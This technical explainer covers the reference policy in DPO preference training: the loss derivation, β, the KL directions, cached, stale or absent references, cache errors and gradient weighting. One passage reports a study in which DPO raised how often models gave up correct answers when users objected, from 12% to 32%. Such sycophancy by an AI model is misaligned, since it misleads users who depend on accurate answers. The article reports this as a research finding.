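# What is lost when preference optimization relies on a stale, cached or missing reference policy

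## Preference training and the model it is measured against

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. Before this step, developers pretrain a neural network to continue text from a very large corpus. They then fine-tune it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) so that it answers questions that the pretrained network might only have continued. Most preference optimization methods keep a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference policy, and the training loss depends on how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's.

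The reference limits how much the model changes, but it takes up memory and computing time. Practitioners therefore store its outputs in advance, keep using it long after the model has diverged from it, replace it with a newer copy, or drop it. The drawbacks of each choice depend on what the reference contributes to the loss.

### Policies, log-probabilities and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x.

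Such probabilities are extremely small. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. Programs therefore add up the token log-probabilities, which here gives a sequence log-probability of about −44.6. Differences between log-probabilities correspond to ratios between probabilities, so a gap of 1 means that one response is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

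A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "winning", l for "losing"). People originally judged which response was better. In most popular datasets today, a strong language model rates answers that other models wrote, as Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ is

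p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / ( exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂) ) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The model leaves no room for circular tastes, in which judges favour A over B, B over C and C over A. It also depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of the training loss relies on this second property.

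### The penalized objective and its optimum

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the policy to earn a high reward from it. They do not maximize the reward alone. The objective is

maximize E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π means the average over responses sampled from the policy π, and KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those same responses. The coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it. A fitted reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from, and a policy that chases reward without restraint can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

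This objective has an exact solution, which takes four steps to find. Both terms are averages over samples from π, so they combine into one:

E_π[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ].

Now write r(x,y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(x,y)/β) and move it into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Summed over all responses, this product does not come to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Its sum is the normalizing constant, or partition function,

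Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

and division by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*. The quantity to minimize is then KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A made-up example with three possible responses shows the effect of β.

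| Response | Reference | Reward | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 33% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 13% | 34% | 66% |

A large β keeps the optimal policy near the reference, while a small β lets the reward dominate. Because the reference probability enters as a factor, a response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the optimal policy, for any finite reward.

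### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for π* is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The intractable constant is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is identical for both:

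r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − β log Z(x).

The two Z(x) terms cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate in one pass over each response. Putting the difference into σ gives the probability of the observed choice. Replacing the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ (θ stands for its adjustable weights), and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

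L = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset, without using a separate reward model or sampling from the policy.

The implicit reward is β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It differs from the reward r only by a term that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has exactly one counterpart of this form, provided the reference gives every response a nonzero probability.

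The loss becomes easier to read in terms of margins. The margin of a pair under a given model is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With Δ_θ for the policy's margin and Δ_ref for the reference's, notation that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, the loss is

L = −log σ( β (Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ).

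Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −55, so Δ_ref is −5. After some training, the policy gives them −62 and −60, so Δ_θ is −2. The margin has improved by 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55. The loss depends only on the change in the gap, so it fell even though the preferred response has become less likely than it was at the start and is still less likely than the rejected one.

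Each pair requires four numbers, two from the policy and two from the reference. The two from the reference don't change while the reference stays frozen, so developers can store them beforehand.

The derivation starts with an objective that includes a KL penalty and averages over everything the policy might write, but it ends with a loss that has no explicit KL penalty and contains only the stored pairs. Lambert describes β as fixing the KL distance in DPO, since training targets the exact solution that β defines. That holds for the ideal minimum, if the policy is flexible enough to represent π* and the comparisons cover all the responses that matter. On a finite dataset, the loss constrains the margins of the pairs in it, which does not by itself establish how much the policy is restrained on other responses.

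### The coefficient β

A larger β means a stronger pull towards the reference in both the objective and the loss. In the loss, this is because the margin needs to grow less to reach a given preference probability. For the implicit rewards to imply a 90% chance that the preferred answer wins, β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) must reach about 2.2, so the margin has to grow by about 22 with β = 0.1 but only 4.4 with β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing forum posts.

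Published descriptions of β often contradict this, and some are internally inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues write the penalty coefficient as τ and set β = 1/τ, which would make a large β a weak pull toward the reference. A few lines later, they give the optimum as proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), which is correct only if β is the penalty coefficient. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), on merging models between rounds of DPO, defines β as the strength of the reference constraint but then lists a large β among the reasons a policy may move too far from the reference. The confusion probably arises partly because β also scales the first training steps, so a large β can move the policy faster early in a run even though minimizing the loss requires less movement in total.

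Values of β are not comparable across implementations either. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on the Apertus family of open Swiss models, gives β = 25 for one DPO stage and β = 0.1 for the next. The first stage used a length-normalized loss, which averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, whereas ordinary DPO sums them. For a pair of 250-token responses, 25 times the average equals 0.1 times the sum, so the two settings may keep the model about equally close to the reference.

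### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions require samples from different models. Reverse KL, which the objective uses, is the average of log(policy/reference) over responses sampled from the trained policy. Forward KL is the average of log(reference/policy) over responses sampled from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how to estimate reverse KL by sampling responses from the current policy, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the differences.

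Reverse and forward KL can differ a good deal. Suppose a reference answers a certain prompt in an ordinary way 99.9% of the time and in a strange way 0.1% of the time, while the trained policy gives each kind of answer half the time. If each kind is treated as a single response, the reverse KL is about 2.8 and the forward KL about 0.7. Reverse KL is large because half the policy's samples are ones the reference almost never produces. A developer estimating forward KL from the reference's samples would see the strange answer only about once in a thousand. Forward KL grows large when the policy has stopped giving answers that the reference gives often.

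Rafailov and colleagues measured reverse KL in a test with a known reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, then used several methods to train it to write positive ones, with an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. Four of the 22 runs used DPO, with β from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 steps, they sampled from the policy and recorded its average reward and average KL from the reference. DPO achieved higher reward at each level of KL than the alternatives, including PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with access to the true reward. DPO training does not require these samples, however, and a developer who runs it on stored pairs without ever sampling from the policy does not learn the KL in either direction. Averaging log-ratios over the stored responses does not give either KL, because a third model may have written those responses.

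### Four models that are easy to confuse

"The original model" and "the distribution the policy started from" can refer to any of several models. The table lists the four that need separate names, both for the procedure in the DPO paper and for the first preference stage of the largest Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Model | What it is | Original DPO recipe | Apertus 1.5 70B, first DPO stage |
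|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The pretrained model whose behaviour one may want to keep | A pretrained language model | The pretrained Apertus model |
| Reference | The model that supplies the comparison in the loss | The SFT checkpoint | By the usual convention, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning |
| Data-generating policy | Whatever wrote the responses in the pairs | The SFT checkpoint | A pool of 24 models, from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters |
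| Current policy | The model as it stands at a given training step | Starts as a copy of the SFT checkpoint | Starts from the checkpoint after reinforcement learning |

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model. In the original recipe, the SFT checkpoint fills two of the roles and is the starting point for a third, which may be why writers often treat them as one. Even the DPO paper departed from the recipe. In its summarization experiment, the rated summaries came from a different SFT model that had been trained in a similar way. For its dialogue experiment, no suitable SFT model existed, so Rafailov and colleagues made a reference by fine-tuning a pretrained model on only the preferred answers. They did this to bring the reference closer to the unknown model that had written the data.

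Software defaults can determine the reference model without anyone stating the choice. The training records behind *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) list no reference model for any DPO run. An audit found that the code makes a frozen copy of whatever model the run starts with. The same configuration therefore used the SFT checkpoint as the reference in runs that followed SFT, and the base model in runs that began directly from Llama-3.1-8B.

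It is important to separate the reference from the data-generating policy because the latter has a large influence of its own. For preference training of the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model, the Allen Institute for AI took the preferred answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), further fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between the two sets of answers improved it.

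Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an unwanted effect of the same design in the 7-billion-parameter instruction version. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models gave in. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. When they trained only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, it was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the weaker model's answers became the preferred ones, it fell to 0.6%. The data contained almost no examples of a model giving in to a user. Both experiments started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same responses, so the gap between 35% and 0.6% comes from which model's answers were preferred.

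The current policy can also generate the data. In online DPO, which the Apertus developers used for the final part of preference training, the model writes new responses for each batch of prompts, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst form the pair. This keeps the data current as the model changes.

### Drift that began before preference training

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the SFT model the typical reference, and Lambert adds that an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint can also be used. The reference is seldom the base model. The model has usually had a good deal of other training before preference training starts, and a pull towards the reference draws it towards the result of all that training.

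A short identity makes this exact. For any response, log(π/π_base) equals log(π/π_ref) plus log(π_ref/π_base). Averaged over samples from the policy, this gives

KL(π‖π_base) = KL(π‖π_ref) + E_π[ log( π_ref(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ) ].

The penalty acts on the first term on the right. If it held the policy exactly at the reference, the first term would be zero and the second would equal KL(π_ref‖π_base), which is how far earlier stages had moved the reference from the base model.

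*Apertus 1.5* reports that after SFT on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long documents, fell from 54.8 to 8.3 at a length of 262,144 tokens, while its scores on short texts held steady. If the developers had gone straight to DPO with this checkpoint as the reference, a policy that matched the reference exactly would also have scored 8.3. Instead, they repaired the loss with a separate round of fine-tuning on long documents.

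Preference training can reverse an earlier change, but the preferences have to drive the reversal. Answers from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model averaged 253 tokens after reinforcement learning and 495 after the preference stage. That stage started from the checkpoint that wrote the short answers, so the push towards longer ones must have come from the preference pairs and the judge.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that studying a single sequence of training stages cannot separate the effects of the latest stage from those inherited from earlier ones. The study therefore compares five training paths, including SFT followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning and then DPO.

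### Drift and uncontrolled drift

Drift is the change in a model's output distribution relative to a specified earlier model. The earlier model has to be specified because a policy can be close to its SFT checkpoint and far from its base model at the same time. Drift is not necessarily a fault, since a model that had not drifted from the reference at all would have learned nothing from the preferences.

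Drift is uncontrolled when neither the training objective nor a stopping rule bounds it. An objective bounds drift if the penalty for moving further from the named model eventually exceeds the gain, as it does with a KL penalty computed on samples from the current policy. A stopping rule may depend on a measured KL or simply end the run early. For example, the last training stage of the smaller Apertus model ran for only 117 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, which, its developers note, leaves the model little room to change. The Olmo 3 developers also found early stopping important in preference tuning, but they chose the stopping point by benchmark scores, which do not limit how the model behaves on other prompts.

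The definition concerns the training procedure, not how far the model moves from its starting point. An unconstrained run may still finish close to where it began because fitting the data required little change or the learning rate was low, and the same procedure may end far away on other data.

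## Fixed, cached, outdated and absent references

For each preference pair, the reference contributes one number to the DPO loss, its margin Δ_ref. Developers can obtain that number in several ways.

| Arrangement | Model behind Δ_ref | What the training code does |
|---|---|---|
| Live reference | One frozen model throughout | Runs it on every batch |
| Offloaded reference | One frozen model throughout | Loads it into GPU memory when needed, then moves it out |
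| Shared-weight reference | The model without its newly trained parts | Switches those parts off and runs the rest |
| Cached reference | One frozen model throughout | Reads log-probabilities computed before training |
| Refreshed reference | A newer copy of the policy from time to time | Runs the latest copy on every batch |
| Absent reference | None | Leaves Δ_ref out |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the policy and the reference share weights because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching the matrices off recovers the original model. But if the matrices had already been trained before preference optimization began, switching them off gives the model from before that training, which is not the policy's starting point.

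Refreshing the reference or leaving it out changes the loss. The other arrangements compute the same loss in different ways, as long as they use the same frozen model.

Dropping Δ_ref is the same as setting it to zero. Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss*, which is based on Hugging Face's code, has an option for this, described as using an implicit reference that gives all responses equal probability. A model that picks every token at random is not such a reference, because it strongly favours short responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its log-probability for a response falls by 11.5 with each extra token. Most published reference-free methods also change other parts of the loss. SimPO, for example, compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a set amount.

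### Why caching leaves the loss unchanged

While the reference stays frozen, its two log-probabilities for a stored pair do not depend on θ, whether a model computes them again at each step or a file holds them. The gradient, which determines how the weights change, is

∇L = −β · σ( −β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ) · ∇Δ_θ.

The reference affects the loss only through the value of Δ_ref. If the cached value equals the live one, and the data order and arithmetic are the same, then the loss and gradient are the same at every step, and so is the trained model. The DPO code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* subtracts the rejected response's reference log-probability from the preferred one's, so a cache could hold a single number per pair. Storing both log-probabilities lets developers track the implicit reward of each response separately.

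Swapping the labels of a pair only reverses the sign of Δ_ref, so the cache also survives a relabelling of the data.

### What caching saves

A cache of reference log-probabilities is much smaller than the reference model. *logprob_cache*, a file that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, covers 259,922 examples scored by the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 SFT model. Storing two four-byte numbers per pair takes about 2 MB, while the model's weights take about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter.

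*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends scoring the dataset once, writing the results to disk and removing the reference from GPU memory. It says this saves about 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model and doubles available memory. The doubling may hold for the memory left over for data, but hardly for the total. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that a resident reference needs no gradient buffers or optimizer states. A common setup uses about 16 bytes for each trained parameter, including those buffers and states, and only 2 for each frozen one. Removing the frozen copy then saves about a ninth of the total, before counting the intermediate results of each batch.

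Measurements agree with this estimate. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared their reference-free method with an ordinary DPO implementation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and eight H100 GPUs. Removing the reference cut peak memory per GPU by about 10% and run time by about 20%. In a footnote, they concede that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference's passes separately from training, but add that this was not standard practice. The Allen Institute for AI's documentation for its training code, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, now describes exactly this procedure. Since caching the reference can save the same memory, the saving is a weak reason to drop it.

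Caching saves less time than dropping the reference, because the reference model still has to score every response once. Over three passes through the data, caching removes two thirds of the reference's work, because the model scores each pair once instead of three times. In a single pass, caching doesn't reduce the work, though the scoring may run faster in larger batches.

Offloading keeps the reference usable, but moving it back and forth takes time. *Reg-DPO* (2025) trains video generators and moves the reference and other frozen parts to the computer's main memory between uses. This reduced peak GPU memory by about 10 GB on average and added about a minute per batch.

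### What a cache cannot supply

A cache holds the reference's log-probabilities only for responses in the dataset. It therefore cannot support online DPO or an estimate of reverse KL, which both need those values for responses newly sampled from the policy. A cache that stores only sequence totals also cannot be used to find the tokens on which the policy and the reference disagree.

Tao and colleagues write that precomputation "fixes the reference policy for the run". A newer reference would give every stored response a new log-probability. Developers can't calculate the new log-probabilities from the cached ones, so they would have to score the whole dataset again.

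Both losses are recoverable if the developers keep the reference checkpoint. They can load it after training or during a pause, sample from the policy, and score the samples under both models. They can do the same with reference-free training if they keep the checkpoint it started from. If the checkpoint is gone, they can still use the cache to run DPO on the old pairs, but not to measure how far the policy has moved on anything else.

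TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, offers several of these arrangements. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, if the user names no reference, TRL uses the initial policy as it was before DPO. Two other options are off by default. The first, `precompute_ref_log_probs`, computes the reference log-probabilities in advance. The second, `sync_ref_model`, periodically replaces the reference with a mixture of itself and the current policy. When enabled, it does this every 512 steps by default, with a weight of 0.6 on the policy.

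TRL does not allow precomputing the reference log probabilities and synchronizing the reference model in the same run, because after the first synchronization the stored values would come from a model no longer in use. A developer who caches these values to save memory therefore cannot refresh the reference during that run. TRL also does not allow precomputation with streaming datasets, or synchronization in LoRA-style training without a separate reference model.

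### Three meanings of "stale"

Writers on preference training call a reference, a cache or a dataset stale, and they may mean any of three separate problems.

| What is out of date | Does the loss use the intended reference values? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The cache comes from the wrong checkpoint | No | Score the responses again |
| The policy has moved far from a correct reference | Yes | None needed for the original objective; refreshing the reference changes the objective |
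| An older or different model wrote the responses | Yes | Generate and label new responses |

A cache can come from the wrong checkpoint through a bookkeeping mistake, such as when someone repeats the SFT stage, saves the new checkpoint under the old name and reuses the old cache. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts model training, advises its customers to tie each reference cache to a version of the tokenizer and the base model, and to recompute it when the base model changes. Ai2's code automates such a check by naming the cache file after a hash, a short fingerprint of the dataset, model, maximum length, type of loss and other settings. According to *logprob_cache*, a run with a different hash will ignore the file. The type of loss matters because a length-normalized loss needs average log-probabilities rather than sums.

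After the policy has moved away from a correct reference, the reference's log-probabilities are still as accurate as they were at the first step, and a live copy would give the same values. However, the old model may no longer be a useful standard of comparison.

How outdated the responses are depends on which model wrote them, not on the reference. Slides in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice* show that the preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2, came from a pool of 22 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Meng and colleagues wanted data closer to the model in training. In one of their two setups, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst. They did this once, before training, so the responses matched the policy at the start but became outdated as it changed.

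Reinforcement learning has a milder version of the same problem when generation and training run in parallel and the responses come from a slightly older copy of the policy. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call a limit on this lag "bounded staleness" in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. Replacing the reference with a newer copy of the policy would not reduce the lag.

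### How an error in the cache changes training

Suppose the cache contains log π_ref(y|x) + δ(y) where it should contain log π_ref(y|x). The error δ(y) may differ from response to response. The reference margin that the loss uses is then Δ_ref + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l), and the loss becomes

L = −log σ( β ( Δ_θ − Δ_ref − [ δ(y_w) − δ(y_l) ] ) ).

Cho's blog post *Continued musing on DPO* describes the reference margin as a target. It uses a hinge loss and shows that, with equal coefficients, the loss drops to zero once the policy's margin is at least Δ_ref. The ordinary DPO loss never reaches zero, but Δ_ref is still the point where the implicit rewards of the two responses are equal. An error in the cache moves this point by δ(y_w) − δ(y_l).

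Cached values affect the loss only through the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If every cached value for a prompt is too high by the same amount, the error cancels, just as β log Z(x) did in the derivation of the loss. An error that grows with length does not cancel when the responses differ in length. Suppose the cache is too high by 0.001 nats (units of natural-log probability) per token, the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The errors are 0.3 and 0.1 nats, so the target margin is 0.2 nats too high. With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ falls by 0.02, and at the start of training the implied probability that the preferred response wins is 49.5% instead of 50%.

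The formula for the optimal policy gives the long-run effect. Putting the faulty reference into it yields

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(δ(y)) · exp(r(x,y)/β) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) + β δ(y)) / β ).

Training with a faulty cache thus has the same optimum as training with a correct one and a reward of r + βδ. The error of 0.001 nats per token acts as a small length bonus. At the optimum, if one response is 200 tokens longer than another, its probability relative to the shorter one is e^0.2, or about 1.22, times what it should be, whatever the value of β. The bias matters because it favors the longer response in every pair, and an error in a single pair would not do the same harm.

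Random per-token errors mostly cancel out. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, ten times the constant error above, the typical total error over this pair's 400 tokens is 0.01 × √400, again 0.2 nats. Across many pairs, random errors add noise but don't favour long or short responses.

Length normalization changes which reference errors cancel. When the loss averages over tokens, an error of 0.001 per token shifts both responses' averages by 0.001, so it cancels. An equal error in the two summed log-probabilities, which would cancel in ordinary DPO, no longer does if the responses differ in length.

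### Where such errors come from

A chat template is the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the cache and the training run use different templates, the reference has scored each response in a different context from the one used to train the policy. The resulting error depends on the response, so it can't be expected to cancel between the preferred and rejected responses. A missing marker at the end of the response does less damage, as long as the reference would have given that marker a high probability after both responses.

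**Truncation.** Hugging Face lists TRL's default maximum length as 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and the trainer cuts anything past that limit from the end of the sequence. If someone builds the cache with this limit but trains with a higher one, the reference's score might omit the last 300 tokens of a long response. If the reference would have given each of those tokens a probability of 0.8, the cached log-probability is too high by 67 nats. With β = 0.1, this shifts the expression inside σ by 6.7, far more than rounding could. When the long response is the preferred one, the pair starts with a loss of about 6.7, and training pushes the policy strongly toward longer responses. When it is the rejected one, the loss starts near zero and the pair has almost no influence.

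Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. TRL disables it by default in both the policy and the reference. With dropout on, a live reference would give slightly different values each time it scored a pair, and some of that noise would average out over several passes through the data. A cache reuses the values from one random draw in every pass.

DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, as in the example code in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, so small errors per token can accumulate. Differences in batch size or hardware can alter the last digits, because computers round after each operation and may add the numbers in another order. Storing the totals in a coarse format causes larger errors. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so a log-probability of about −300 can be off by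 up to 1 nat. The usual 32-bit format reduces this error to a few hundred-thousandths of a nat.

Precision also affects live references. Besta and colleagues note that developers often quantize the frozen reference, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes the model slightly, and δ(y) is the quantized model's log-probability for a response minus the original's. Software defaults can also cause an unintended mismatch. TRL loads a policy in 32-bit precision when the user supplies only its name, but a reference that the user loads separately takes its precision from the model's configuration.

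### A test before the first update

If training starts from the reference model, every fault of this kind that affects the stored pairs is visible before the first update. At that point log π_θ(y|x) equals log π_ref(y|x) for every response, so every implicit reward is β × 0 = 0. Every margin is therefore also 0, and since σ(0) is one half, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. This starting loss doesn't depend on β or the quality of the data. WalkingLabs gives this calculation in a tutorial to explain why DPO logs begin near that value.

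The equality holds only until the first update. In the tutorial's sample log, the loss had fallen to 0.599 by step 15. By default, TRL reports averages over ten steps and does not report the first step separately, so the test requires evaluating the model before training begins.

An average starting loss of 0.693 is only weak evidence that the reference is correct. In the example with 0.001 nats of error per token, the pair with the longer preferred response starts at a loss of 0.703 and a pair with the lengths swapped starts at 0.683, so the two average 0.693. The fault shows in the individual implicit rewards, which are −0.03 for the 300-token responses and −0.01 for the 100-token ones. Plotting the starting rewards against length would show a straight line. A few very large values would suggest truncation instead, and a small scatter around zero would point to rounding or dropout.

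The share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward is less useful here, because exact ties make it 0% if they count as failures and 50% if they count as half. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* lists 0.500 for its untrained models. TRL counts only pairs where the preferred response scores strictly higher, so a first value of zero does not necessarily indicate a fault.

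A nonzero result means that the reference values and the starting policy's own values disagree. It does not show which is wrong, and agreement does not prove that the reference is the intended one. If a developer starts a new run from a half-trained checkpoint without naming a reference, TRL uses that checkpoint as the reference. The new run passes the test perfectly, even though the policy is now pulled towards the half-trained model instead of the original one.

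Developers who choose a reference that differs from the starting policy should expect the test to fail. The study of reference policies used two stronger models as references and found that a stronger reference helped only when it was similar to the model in training. Pre-DPO also uses a different reference, a model that has already been optimized. In these cases, the starting implicit rewards are β times a real difference between two models, so a nonzero value does not indicate an error. Developers can still check a cache by loading the reference, rescoring a sample of the stored responses with the training run's settings, and comparing the results with the cached values.

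## How a reference slows training on each pair

When the policy starts as a copy of its reference, every pair starts with the same loss. As training proceeds, the losses diverge, and the reference margin affects how much each pair still contributes to the gradient.

### The weight in the gradient

Write m for the gain in margin, Δ_θ − Δ_ref, so that the loss for one pair is −log σ(βm). The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z). The chain rule multiplies this by β and by the gradient of m. Since Δ_ref is a constant, the gradient of m is the same as that of Δ_θ. The result is the gradient given earlier, here with Δ_θ written out:

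∇L = −β · σ(−βm) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ].

A training step moves the model against this gradient. The bracket sets the direction, toward a higher log-probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response. The reference probabilities appear only in σ(−βm), a number between 0 and 1 that weights the pair.

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair's weight starts at 0.5 and falls as its margin grows. The table lists the gain, in nats, needed to bring the weight down to lower values.

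| β | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 220 | 460 |

Progress on a single pair slows sharply. Under plain gradient descent with β = 0.1, a gain of 46 nats takes about ten times as many steps as a gain of 22, if the bracket stays the same size. The usual optimizer, AdamW, weakens this effect because it divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When the weights of all pairs shrink together, that average shrinks too, so the updates regain much of their size. The weights then mainly determine which pairs dominate an update and have less effect on how far the model moves overall.

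### Slowing down without pulling back

The KL penalty in RLHF, by contrast, can reverse a change in the policy, and it applies to any response the policy samples. It subtracts β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the response's reward. Once a response has become too likely relative to π_ref for the reward it earns, its net reward drops below the average for that prompt, and the next update makes it less likely again.

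The DPO weight never falls below zero, so the reference can shrink an update that moves the policy away from it but cannot reverse that update. It does this only on the stored pairs. The reference is in effect a soft stopping rule for each pair, which is much weaker than a penalty on the whole distribution.

Conflicting labels can keep the margin from growing indefinitely. Suppose 70% of judges prefer one response to another and the dataset contains all their votes. Each majority vote pushes the margin up with weight σ(−βm), and each minority vote pushes it down with weight σ(βm). The two sides balance when σ(βm) = 0.7, which for β = 0.1 means a gain of 8.5 nats, the same as at the ideal optimum π*. But preference datasets usually hold only one label for each pair. With only the majority's label, the weight at a gain of 8.5 nats is still 0.3, and the loss keeps falling however large the margin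 becomes. Opposite labels on similar pairs limit the margin to some extent, unless the model learns each pair individually.

### Whether the slowdown protects other skills

Lin and Han (2026) argue in *Surgical Post-Training* that the fading weight preserves a model's existing abilities. They collected maths problems that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, had answered wrongly. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correct the answers while changing as little else as possible, which gave about 4,000 pairs of original and corrected answers.

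They compared plain fine-tuning on the corrected answers, DPO on the pairs, and a control they call Reward-SFT. Reward-SFT also uses only the corrected answers, but its loss is −log σ(r), where r is the implicit reward of the corrected answer. Its gradient is the plain fine-tuning gradient multiplied by β(1 − σ(r)). Neither Reward-SFT nor plain fine-tuning uses the rejected answers, so those answers can't explain any difference between the two.

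The table shows their results, together with two versions of SPoT, the method they propose. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and Connect4 tests whether it can find winning moves in a board game. Neither task appeared in the training data.

| Training | Maths (average of six tests) | IFEval | Connect4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 | 10.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.5 | 80.0 | 14.1 |
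| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 | 31.8 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 83.7 | 35.2 |
| SPoT, fading weights | 51.5 | 85.8 | 31.1 |
| SPoT, shifted weights | 52.1 | 84.8 | 36.0 |

Plain fine-tuning improved the maths score but lost 3 points on instruction-following. DPO and Reward-SFT kept the instruction-following but gained almost nothing in maths, which suggests that they may have forgotten less because they learned less. Two results count against this explanation. DPO and Reward-SFT both tripled the Connect4 score, and SPoT gained more in maths than plain fine-tuning while also improving on IFEval.

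A more serious problem is that the learning rates differ. Lin and Han tuned them separately and list 5 × 10⁻⁶ for plain fine-tuning and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for SPoT. A rate five times as high can by itself move a model much further, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

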